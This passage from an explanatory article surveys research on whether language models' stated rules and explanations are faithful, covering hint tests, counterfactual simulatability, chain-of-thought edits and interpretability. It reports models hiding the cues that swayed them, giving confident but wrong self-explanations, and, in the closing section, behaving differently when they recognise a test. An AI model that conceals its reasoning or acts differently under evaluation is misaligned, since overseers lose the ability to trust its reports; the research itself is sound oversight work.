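|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie (13 billion parameters) | 93.8% | 76.1% | 43.8% | 1.0% |
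| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 99.0% | 89.8% | 44.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93.1% | 100% | 71.9% |

GPT-3 could apply these rules but almost never state them, and it did no better than chance when choosing between two statements. GPT-4 did far better on both.

Sherburn and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-3 by training it further (finetuning) to label strings, until it was more than 90% accurate on both ordinary and altered strings for ten rules. It still couldn't state any of the ten. Next, they trained it on correct statements of nine of the rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It scored 0% on seven of the ten and above 15% on only one. GPT-3 did better at choosing between two statements, beating chance on nine of the ten rules after similar training.

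Sherburn and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on all but one type of alteration and tested it on the type they had left out. When they left out strings with added formatting marks, it scored above 90% on only three of the ten rules. So part of the failure may be because GPT-3 was, in some cases, following a slightly different rule from the intended one. Even so, they would have accepted a correct description of whatever rule it was following.

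Nobody seems to have published a rerun of ArticulateRules on current models, but two later experiments use a similar idea. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary characters. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight and trained the model only on the resulting choices. They then asked it, in separate conversations, how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

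Plunkett and colleagues compared these reports with the weights implied by the model's new choices, rather than the weights they had meant to teach it. This is the right comparison for an examiner because a report can be faithful even if the training didn't fully work. The correlation was 0.54. For GPT-4o without the training, asked the same questions, it was only 0.10, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. After the model was trained on accurate reports for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74. Some of the remaining gap may be measurement error, since they estimated each character's five weights from only 50 choices.

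*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also trained models on randomly generated preferences. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters made good decisions but had negative faithfulness scores. Only a model with 32 billion parameters reported the new preferences faithfully. At one point in its training, it scored 0.92 on decisions and 0.83 on faithfulness, although nobody had trained it to report anything. At an earlier point, its decisions were only slightly worse, but its reports weren't faithful. A model that performs a task well may therefore not be able to describe how it does it.

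Even a correct statement of the rule doesn't show that the model observed its own processing. In ArticulateRules the labelled examples are in the prompt, so a model could work out the rule from them as any reader would. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found this problem in an experiment that others had taken as evidence of introspection. Llama models had learned to predict labels computed from their own internal activations, but a simple classifier that saw only the input words predicted the labels at least as well. Singh and colleagues consider Plunkett and colleagues' controls strong, but note that the models' reports in that study might come from stored knowledge about themselves rather than from observing the decision as it happens.

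A correct statement of the rule is useful to an examiner wherever it came from, but its origin affects how far to trust the model's next statement. A model that infers its rule from the examples may state it correctly when the examples make it obvious, but get it wrong when it is using a cue nobody would suspect.

### Unintended rules, faithfully stated

A stated rule can be the wrong rule for the task and still be the one the model used. In Beger and colleagues' study, the models read each puzzle grid as a table of numbers, with a number for each colour. About 30% of the rules they stated that fitted every worked example were not what the puzzle's designers intended. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom shapes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fits every worked example, but Gemini's output grid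 was wrong. When the answer was correct and the rule was clear enough to classify, 3.9% of people's rules were unintended, compared with 20.9% of o3's.

The researchers judged that the stated rule matched the grid in 92% to 98% of the text puzzles they could assess, depending on the model. Many of those matches are weak evidence that the model used the rule it stated, because the intended and unintended rules often produce the same grid. The wrong grids are more informative. For about 61 of its 117 wrong grids, o3 stated an unintended rule that fitted all the worked examples. Its rule and grid disagreed in only 2% of cases overall, so most of those 61 grids must have matched the stated rule rather than the intended one.

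Loo and colleagues found the same contrast. For the simpler rules, 96.3% of GPT-4's labels fitted the rule it stated, but its final statement was equivalent to the true rule for only 44.1% of these rules. Agreement with the stated rule is weak evidence here that GPT-4 used it, because the true rule also fitted 93.4% of the labels in the last quarter of the sets. The harder rules, such as "the only blue object", separate the stated rule from the true one much better. For these, the stated rule fitted 95.5% of GPT-4's labels in the sample the researchers checked, while the true rule fitted only 68.7% of its labels in the last quarter. GPT-4 found none of the harder rules, but it mostly labelled the shapes as its stated rules implied.

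If a model faithfully states an unintended rule, the examiner can use that rule to predict where the model will go wrong. Gemini's rule depends on the colour numbers, so changing which number stands for which colour could change which shapes it removes, while the intended rule would still remove the same two.

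## What tests of explanations on new inputs have found

An examiner can check one stated rule with a few well-chosen queries. To learn how far to trust explanations in general, researchers have scored thousands of them with two kinds of test. One measures how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions of the model's answers. The other adds a cue to the prompt and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions using it.

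### Measuring the gain in prediction

*Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an observer (a person or another model) can predict the target model's answer to a counterfactual, which is a changed version of the original input. The usual test has four steps.

1. The target model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The observer sees the question, the answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts the target model's answer to the changed version.
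3. The observer predicts again, this time with the explanation as well.
4. The target model answers the changed question, and the researcher marks both predictions.

The gain is the accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. An observer who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

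normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain is 0.10 / 0.30, so the explanation has removed a third of the errors. A score of 1 means the observer predicts perfectly with the explanation, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse.

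The observer interprets the explanation, so nobody has to turn it into a precise rule first. But the score then depends on the observer as well as on the explanation.

### A favourable result

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models made yes/no decisions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. Six of the seven sets of cases came from tables of data, and the seventh consisted of traffic dilemmas like the one GPT-5.2 faced. For the tables, each changed input was another real record that differed from the first in at most two features. Using real records avoids the medically impossible patients that invented edits can produce. The study used 7,000 pairs of inputs, and five models acted as observers.

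Explanations from all 18 models improved the observers' predictions. The average gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain from 11.0% to 36.5%. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, removing 35% of their errors. Scores rose steadily with size among the Qwen models but not among the proprietary ones. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5.

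Even a perfect explanation would have scored below 100%, because the models sometimes give different answers to the same question. The researchers estimated that the best attainable score, from always predicting the model's most common answer, was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores for both models were about 35%, so randomness explains less than half of the gap between those scores and 100%.

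The normalised gain also varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for the traffic dilemmas, where explanations from all the Gemma models made the observers' predictions worse (−30.4% for Gemma 3 12B).

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations met this definition. That figure probably overstates the harm, because it includes any cases in which all five would have been wrong without the explanation.

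In the income-prediction task, misleading explanations were more common when the two records differed in education, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. The researchers conclude that the failures mostly reflect difficulty in describing the main criteria, not concealment of bias. This is compatible with the small effect of religion that Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan decisions, because an influence that changes a few decisions in a hundred would hardly affect how often five observers are all wrong.

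The target models also rated their confidence in each answer, and these ratings could help an examiner decide which explanations to check first. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 11.9 points when the model reported high confidence, but by only 4.5 when it reported low confidence. Yet the confident answers were no more likely to be correct. The pattern was consistent for the leading proprietary models but not for the smaller open-weight ones.

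### Does a model explain itself better than others can?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help observers as much as the target model's own. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The observers did slightly better with the target model's own explanation. Its advantage in normalised gain ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5.

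In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet's listed several factors, including low pay and an entry-level job. The models disagreed about an altered version of the employee, with more education and more time at the company. All five observers predicted the model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

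Such cases were not typical. Explanations from other model families produced 88% to 95% of the normalised gain from the models' own explanations. Observers could therefore have learned most of what they did from another capable model's explanations.

The researchers attribute the rest to privileged self-knowledge, which they say a model's behaviour alone would not reveal. Their test doesn't establish this, because the outside model had to match only one of the target's answers. An outside model given thousands of those answers might explain the target just as well.

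Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether models have useful inside knowledge of their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change a target model's behaviour. They trained each model once on 23,944 examples about itself and once on the same number about the other. Inside knowledge should have made each model better at predicting its own behaviour than the other model was after the same training, but neither model was better.

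The second experiment suggests that the small advantage could come from a model's familiarity with its own habits, which other models can learn from its record. It doesn't refute the first experiment, because the two used different models and tasks. Either way, it is worth asking a second model to explain the target's answers and adding its suggestions to the candidate rules.

### Less favourable results

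Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them taken from real conversations with chatbots. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picked out unexpected behaviour and tried 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause.

In 26 of 30 responses explaining code that contained a function called randomNum(max, min), Gemma 3 27B wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9. The true range is 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the two parameters a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had led to the mistake.

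The researchers turned these experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change the behaviour". They called a claim true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the frequency changed by 15 points or less. The false claims were hard to spot because the investigator had thought each one worth testing.

Five observers, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, judged these claims with and without the target model's explanation of its behavior. The explanations did not improve the observers' judgments for either target model, Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

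Karvonen and colleagues then trained both targets on the investigators' findings to produce the same kind of explanation. The new explanations helped the weakest observers, but the strongest observers were less accurate with them than when they read only the conversation. The explanations sounded confident and named specific edits that would supposedly change the behaviour, but they were often wrong.

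None of three tools that read the target's internal activations improved Opus 4.8's predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the true claims.

#### People as observers

In Hong and Roth's January 2026 study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, twenty-eight people predicted GPT-4's answers to changed versions of yes/no questions. The original questions required some general knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Hong and Roth changed each question in seven ways, for instance by replacing "all" with "some" or by adding a relevant fact.

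Explanations raised the participants' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. With 700 predictions in each condition, a difference that small could easily be chance. The participants' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, which is worrying for anyone who relies on such explanations.

The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, and could mislead when it contained a striking but irrelevant detail. One participant read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The participant had guessed correctly before seeing the explanation.

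The same study used two language models as observers, and their scores improved far more than people's. The weaker model gained 30 to 32 percentage points on average and the stronger one 15 to 16. Part of the difference between people and models may come from the scoring. People had to guess, while the models could decline to answer if the evidence seemed insufficient. Without explanations, the weaker model scored 40.5% on one type of question, below the 50% expected from guessing, so unanswered questions probably counted as wrong. An explanation could then raise the score just by making the model more likely to answer.

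A model observer is also a poor substitute for a person here. Its predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time.

#### Different kinds of explanation

In June, the same two researchers compared several kinds of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). They gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a passage and a question about it. Some of the questions had no answer in the passage. GPT-5 mini then tried to predict the model's exact answer to a second question about the same passage, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

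The models wrote some of the explanations themselves, either as a chain of thought before the answer or as a short reason after it. Others were *feature attributions*, which identify the parts of the input that most affected the output. The researchers found these parts by altering pieces of the passage and observing how the answer changed, then put the result into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

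| Explanation | Gain in exact predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reason given after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word or short span | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluent rewriting seems to have removed most of what made the attributions useful, so an examiner who shows them to an observer should quote the influential sentence in full.

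Chain of thought's lead may come partly from reasoning that reveals the second answer. In an example the paper presents as a success, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning already states that the passage doesn't mention that office. An observer can predict the answer from this without learning anything about how the model decides.

A transfer test supports this suspicion. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that helped predict any of the models' answers.

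### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Target's task | Changed input | Observer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Yes/no decisions about described cases | Mostly a similar real record | Five models | 3.8 to 10.8 |
| Hong and Roth, January | Yes/no general knowledge | An altered question | 28 people | 2.0 |
| Hong and Roth, January | The same | The same | Weaker model | 30 to 32 |
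| Hong and Roth, January | The same | The same | Stronger model | 15 to 16 |
| Hong and Roth, June | Answers from a passage | Another question on the passage | GPT-5 mini | −1.1 to 24.0 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Surprising behaviour in conversations | An edit that might change it | Five models | No improvement before training |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that they disagree with Mayne and colleagues partly because the tasks differ in what an explanation has to cover. A patient's record lists perhaps ten features, and a useful explanation only has to identify which of them mattered and in what direction. A long conversation contains hundreds of possible causes, and the real one may be as minor as the name of a parameter.

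The choice of cases probably affected the result too. The investigator selected behaviour because it was unexpected, so an ordinary, plausible explanation was likely to miss the cause. The result is a reason to be cautious about explanations of strange behaviour, which are often the ones people most want, but it is weaker evidence about explanations of routine decisions.

Which kind of explanation is more useful also depends on how the inputs are changed. In the June study, chain of thought was far more useful than a reason given after the answer. The observer had to guess what the model would extract from the passage, so any extra detail about the passage could help. Mayne and colleagues found the reverse when they compared the two for the Qwen models. Their observer needed to know the decision criteria, which were clearer in a 135-word explanation than in 722 words of reasoning.

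Without explanations, the five observers in Mayne and colleagues' study were too ready to expect a different answer whenever the input changed. When the target's answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time. Explanations cut this to between 12% and 20%. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from reducing this bias, which an explanation can do without being right about the cause of the target's answer. The comparison with other models' explanations is useful because those explanations should reduce the bias too.

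### Hint tests

In a *hint test*, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question with and without a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the answer switches to D when the cue is present, the researcher checks the model's reasoning for a statement that the cue affected the choice.

This in effect compares two candidate rules, one of which includes the cue. In the running example, suppose a user adds, "A mathematician told me that 24 is in the set." The rule "powers of two" predicts a no with or without this sentence. The rule "powers of two, and any number an expert vouches for" predicts a no without it and a yes with it. Suppose the target model switches from no to yes when the sentence is added. Both rules predict the initial no, so only the yes separates them, and at a noise rate of 10% it favours the rule with the cue by a factor of 9. If the model's reasoning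 still mentions only powers of two, its stated rule is probably incomplete.

We would learn nothing from the same remark about 32, because both rules already predict a yes. A hint test works only when the hint suggests an answer that the model wouldn't otherwise give.

Models sometimes switch answers for reasons unrelated to the cue. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that randomness or small differences in the prompt changed models' answers 1% to 5% of the time. With a cue, reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length) switched to the suggested answer about 10% to 30% of the time. If 20% of answers switched and 2% would have switched anyway, the cue didn't cause a tenth of the switches. Faithful reasoning wouldn't mention the cue in those cases, so the best possible score would be about 90%. Running each version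 several times, as Karvonen and colleagues did, filters out most of these switches.

#### From 2025 to 2026

The January 2025 results from Chua and Evans are now dated, but people still quote them. When a professor's opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, the corresponding model without the reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged other cues less often. The rate was 34% for a long argument for the suggested answer and 25% for a black square beside that answer. When the user merely asked "Are you sure?", it almost never said that the question had changed its mind. A single percentage for a model therefore means little unless the cue is specified.

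Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six types of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

The scores also depend on who or what decides whether a passage counts as an acknowledgement. Chua and Evans required the reasoning to say that the cue had influenced the answer, so merely repeating the cue did not count. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

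The same study used a keyword count and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models suppress what they know. But keywords can also match reasoning that only repeats the hint, and a short final answer has less room to mention the hint. Whatever the cause of the gap, an examiner should read the private reasoning if available.

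#### Acknowledging a cue that made no difference

A model that attributed every answer to the cue would get a perfect score on the tests described so far. To catch this, a test also needs cases in which the model would have given the same answer without the cue. Karvonen and colleagues used 150 cases of each kind, in which they gave the model multiple-choice questions and asked why it had chosen its answer. The last column of the table is the first percentage divided by the second, which measures how strongly a mention of the cue favours the rule that includes it.

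| Who explains the answer | Mentions the cue when it mattered | Mentions it when it didn't | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 9% | 1% | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 59% | 58% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 38% | 3% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 70% | 29% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, explaining Qwen3.5-397B's answers | 91% | 36% | 2.5 |

Training on explanations made Qwen3-8B mention the cue far more often, but its mentions became worthless as evidence, because it now blamed the cue just as often when the cue had done nothing. The untrained 397B model was silent in most of the cases where the cue mattered. When it did mention the cue, though, it was usually right. (The factors for the untrained models are rough, since 3% of 150 is only four or five cases.)

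#### Do hint tests still work?

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests will stop being informative as models improve, because the hints won't mislead better models. They quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether reasoning is faithful.

Karvonen and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for questions on which a cue consistently led Qwen3.5-397B to a wrong answer. They found few, and the answer key seemed to be wrong for many of those, so they had to let the cue point to any option, including the correct one.

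Young's results suggest the opposite. The total of 41,832 runs is consistent with running each of 12 models on 498 questions, once without a hint and six times with different hints. That would make 35,856 runs with hints, and the answer changed in 10,276 of them (29%). The models were open-weight and available by early 2026, and the strongest current models may be harder to sway.

Both sides can be right, because the dispute is mostly about particular cues. If a professor's opinion no longer changes any answers, it is as uninformative as the remark about 32, but another cue may still change some. Karvonen and colleagues found one they hadn't planted, in a prompt that asked Qwen3-8B to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the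 researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30.

Finding such cues takes more work than adding a professor's opinion. A full investigation by Claude Opus cost about one or two dollars in model calls, though a cheaper model could do it for less than a tenth of that.

### How the choice of inputs changes the score

An explanation cannot improve a prediction that the observer would get right anyway. In the running example, suppose that an observer knows the four candidate rules and their starting weights but hasn't read the target model's statement. For each number, the observer predicts the answer with more total weight and tosses a coin if the weights are equal. After reading the statement "powers of two", the observer applies that rule instead.

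The table compares a target model that really follows "powers of two" with one that says so but follows "even numbers".

| Test inputs | Statement true: accuracy without → with | Statement false: accuracy without → with |
|---|---|---|
| The 53 numbers on which all four rules agree | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| All numbers from 1 to 100 | 85% → 100% | 70% → 55% |
| 24, 40, 48, 56, 72, 80, 88 and 96 | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% |

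The true and false statements get the same score on the first set. The normalised gain on all 100 numbers is 100% for the true statement and −50% for the false one. The eight numbers in the last row give the clearest contrast, but the statement would make less difference in ordinary use.

The January study found the same thing. Without explanations, people predicted GPT-4's answers with 82% accuracy when the new question differed only in a word such as "some" or "all", and explanations added just 2 points. Many people had correctly assumed that the answer would stay the same. But explanations can also add little when the starting accuracy is low. On questions written by GPT-4, accuracy rose only from 46% to 47%, perhaps because the explanations didn't address what had changed.

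Better observers also leave less room for improvement. The next table shows the accuracies that Mayne and colleagues report for each observer and the normalised gain calculated from them.

| Observer | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
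| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

Normalising is meant to correct for a high starting point, but the two best observers still have the lowest scores. The errors they make without an explanation may be the hardest to fix, including those caused by randomness in the target's answers. If an observer is already right 95% of the time and its remaining errors all come from this randomness, even a perfect explanation will score zero.

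An explanation of one decision is also most informative about similar cases. For Qwen3-32B, the normalised gain fell as Mayne and colleagues raised the maximum number of differing features from one to three and then five. A test that uses only close neighbours will therefore make explanations look more broadly useful than they are.

An examiner running such a test should therefore name the observer and report both the observer's accuracy without explanations and the gain from adding them. It also helps to give separate scores for a random sample and for the inputs on which the stated rule and the alternative rules predict different outputs.

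## Rules that no test input can tell apart

Suppose the target model outputs yes for multiples of 4 and no for all other whole numbers. It might divide each number by 4 and check for a remainder, or it might check only the last two digits, which is enough because 100 is a multiple of 4. Both procedures give the same output for every whole number, so no test number can tell them apart, and they end up in one equivalence class whatever comparison set the examiner uses.

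Rules that give the same output on every input predict the model's answers equally well. The difference between them matters if the model has described its steps. If it writes "I divided 316 by 4 and found no remainder", test inputs can show that it accepts multiples of 4, but not whether it divided anything.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one internal path estimates the rough size of the total while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1. Without errors, both methods give the right total for any two numbers, so correct answers can't show which one the model used. Errors might, since forgetting to carry gives 85, while a poor estimate could give either 85 or 105. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language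 Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* proposes another procedure for three mid-sized models, which represent numbers on a kind of helix and manipulate it to add.

Researchers disagree about whether it matters which procedure the model uses. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) discusses this view and points to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) instead calls for explanations that describe the causal mechanism inside the network. Similarly, an earlier version of *CoT Is Not Explainability* (Barez and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking a model's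 written reasoning against its internals.

Queries can test a model's statement about its outputs, such as "I accept multiples of 4." Testing a statement about its process, such as "I divided by 4," requires changing something between the input and the answer. Anyone who reads a chain of thought to find out how the model reached its answer is relying on statements about process.

### Changing the written steps

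Wang and colleagues did this in the arithmetic experiment described earlier by changing 18 to 30 in the chain 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. The edit separates models that use the middle step from models that skip it, and it also reveals a third procedure that appeared during training.

| How the model gets its answer | Original chain | After changing 18 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| From the middle step | 96 | 11 |
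| From the first expression | 96 | 96 |
| From both, if they agree | 96 | close to a random guess |

If the first two procedures are exact and equally probable, ordinary prompts give no information about which one the model uses, but this edit gives one bit.

Wang and colleagues trained small three-layer models from scratch on two million chains, with varying rates of error in the first expression and the middle step. They gave each model 1,000 new prompts and let it write its own middle step. They replaced the first number in that step with a random one from 0 to 96 and recorded how often the model's most probable answer stayed the same. A model that always used the middle step would keep its answer about 1% of the time, when the random number matched the old one, and a model that always skipped the step would keep it every time.

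The measured rate stayed near zero until errors in the middle steps passed the critical level, then rose sharply. That level was higher when the first expression was harder to work out, presumably because skipping the middle step then saved less effort. The procedure could also change during training. With errors in about 1% of first expressions and 10% of middle steps, a model first used the middle step, then used both procedures for a period, and finally skipped the step. These are tiny models with one step of reasoning, so the critical error rates are weak evidence about commercial models.

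A model that compares both expressions (third row of the table) will usually change its answer after the edit. This looks like reliance on the middle step, but the model won't reliably answer 11. The examiner should therefore compare the new answer with the one each procedure predicts, not just count changes.

An edit can also change the process it is meant to measure. Kang (2026), in a master's project at Brown University, found cases where the intervention altered the causal relations between reasoning steps. Earlier research on model internals found backup mechanisms that take over when a researcher disables the usual one. When this happens, removing a step may leave the answer unchanged even though the model normally uses that step.

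Cutting the reasoning short has a similar weakness. A model that gives the same answer without its last five steps doesn't need them, but it may still use them when they are there. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to a student who already knows the answer but still writes out the derivation and gives the result it leads to. The post's solution is to alter the answer the model seems to have computed beforehand and see whether its final answer changes. The earlier answer isn't in the text, so the experimenter has to alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally.

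### Changing the activations

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They found internal features that represented Texas and replaced them with features for California, and Claude's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A model that works out the state first and then its capital would make this change, so the result is good evidence that Claude uses these two steps and doesn't simply recall "Austin".

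The same kind of test can compare a model's stated rule with the process behind its answers. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a student project at Brown, tried this with a small Llama model on the task from Loo and colleagues' study of GPT-4. The model saw labelled shapes, labelled a new one, and then stated the rule. The project compared a normal run with one in which disturbed inputs made the model mislabel the new shape. Copying activations from one run to the other, a few layers and positions at a time, showed which parts of the network controlled the label.

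If a single internal representation of the rule produced both the label and the statement, some of these copies should have changed both. For the two rules tested, "not a circle" and "blue or a circle", the stated rule never changed when the label did. In a separate test, swapping the label after the model had written it changed the stated rule about 90% of the time. This suggests the model made up a rule to fit the label.

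These results are preliminary, with only one run per rule in the copying experiment. They are also hard to reconcile with each other, because the model always gave its label before its rule. If swapping the label usually changes the rule, copies that flipped the label should have changed the rule too. The project also found that small models were poor at labelling and stating rules together. The numbers are therefore weak evidence, but the design is worth repeating on a stronger model.

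### Several internal accounts of one network

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out, from a network's internal parts, what algorithm it carries out. Méloux and colleagues asked whether its usual tests pick out a single algorithm. They trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is yes when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR has only four possible inputs, so anyone can test them all. Many procedures still compute it, including these:

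- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Swapping activations should help to choose between them. When A = 1 and B = 0, the answer is yes, and the first procedure's intermediate result "A and B" is 0. The experimenter overwrites the neurons thought to hold that result with their values from a run where both inputs are 1. If the network uses the first procedure and those neurons hold "A and B", the answer should become no. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

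The researchers searched for ways to match two candidate procedures to the network's neurons and found 159 with a perfect score, including some for each procedure. They also worked in the other direction, starting from *circuits*, parts of the network that reproduce its answers on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits, each of which could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways.

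As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but selecting for simplicity still left more than one interpretation.

Many of these accounts differ only in where a procedure is located, which wouldn't matter to an examiner who wants to know whether the model divided by 4. The more serious finding is that two different procedures passed the test perfectly.

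#### How later work responded

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that the test can be even weaker. An experimenter needs some way to translate activations into the procedure's variables, and most studies allow only linear translations. The paper proved that if any translation is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. Language models with random weights couldn't complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", yet they reached 100% accuracy on the swaps for that task. If every procedure can reach a perfect score, that score leaves the odds between them unchanged.

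Allowing only linear translations avoids this result, but some models seem to store some information nonlinearly. An examiner should at least choose the kind of translation before searching, and repeat the search on an untrained network. If the untrained network also scores high, the original score is not evidence for the proposed rule.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) accept that many explanations can fit a model and ask the easier question of whether two models use the same procedure. They built 600 models that detect whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, using four procedures based on sorting and two based on counting. All the models were at least 96% accurate. A score based on the similarity of their internal representations, where 1 means the models can't be told apart, averaged 0.43 between sorting models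 and 0.01 between sorting and counting models. So internal evidence can separate procedures whose outputs are nearly the same. But an examiner would need a comparison model whose procedure is already known to use the method on a target model.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether different circuits mean different procedures. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, varying how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits looked different but worked about equally well on one another's prompts. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The method can detect separate mechanisms, since it found a difference in small models trained to use two.

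Mahale (*Explanation Multiplicity*, 2026) got a much less reassuring result from GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. Mahale varied the settings of the circuit search, using only values from published software, and converted each circuit into a standard statement about how the model works. Of the 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement, and 73.2% of pairs of statements disagreed. About 48% of the statements attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 44% to late ones. Some of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but 27% of pairs still disagreed when size was held fixed and only the layers were compared.

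The results may differ because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the prompts and kept the search method the same, while Mahale changed the method. His study covers one old model and one task, and the circuits were more consistent than random ones of the same size. But it suggests that a circuit found with one choice of settings partly reflects those settings. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect several answers, proving that circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same behaviour.

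Internal evidence therefore doesn't settle which procedure a model uses, though it can count strongly against a particular account. Suppose a model's explanation of its answer includes computing a remainder, but changing anything inside the model that resembles a remainder doesn't affect the answer. This is strong evidence against the explanation, although a backup mechanism or a badly chosen translation could be hiding the effect.

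### When the model recognises the test

The rival procedures discussed so far give the same answers on every input. A model that recognises tests poses a different problem, because it answers differently in ordinary use. Suppose the target model follows "powers of two" when a prompt looks like a test and "even numbers" otherwise. If it recognises every test, all the examiner's queries will support "powers of two", yet that rule is wrong on 45 of the numbers from 1 to 100 in ordinary use. The random sample at the end of a run won't reveal the error, because those queries are tests too.

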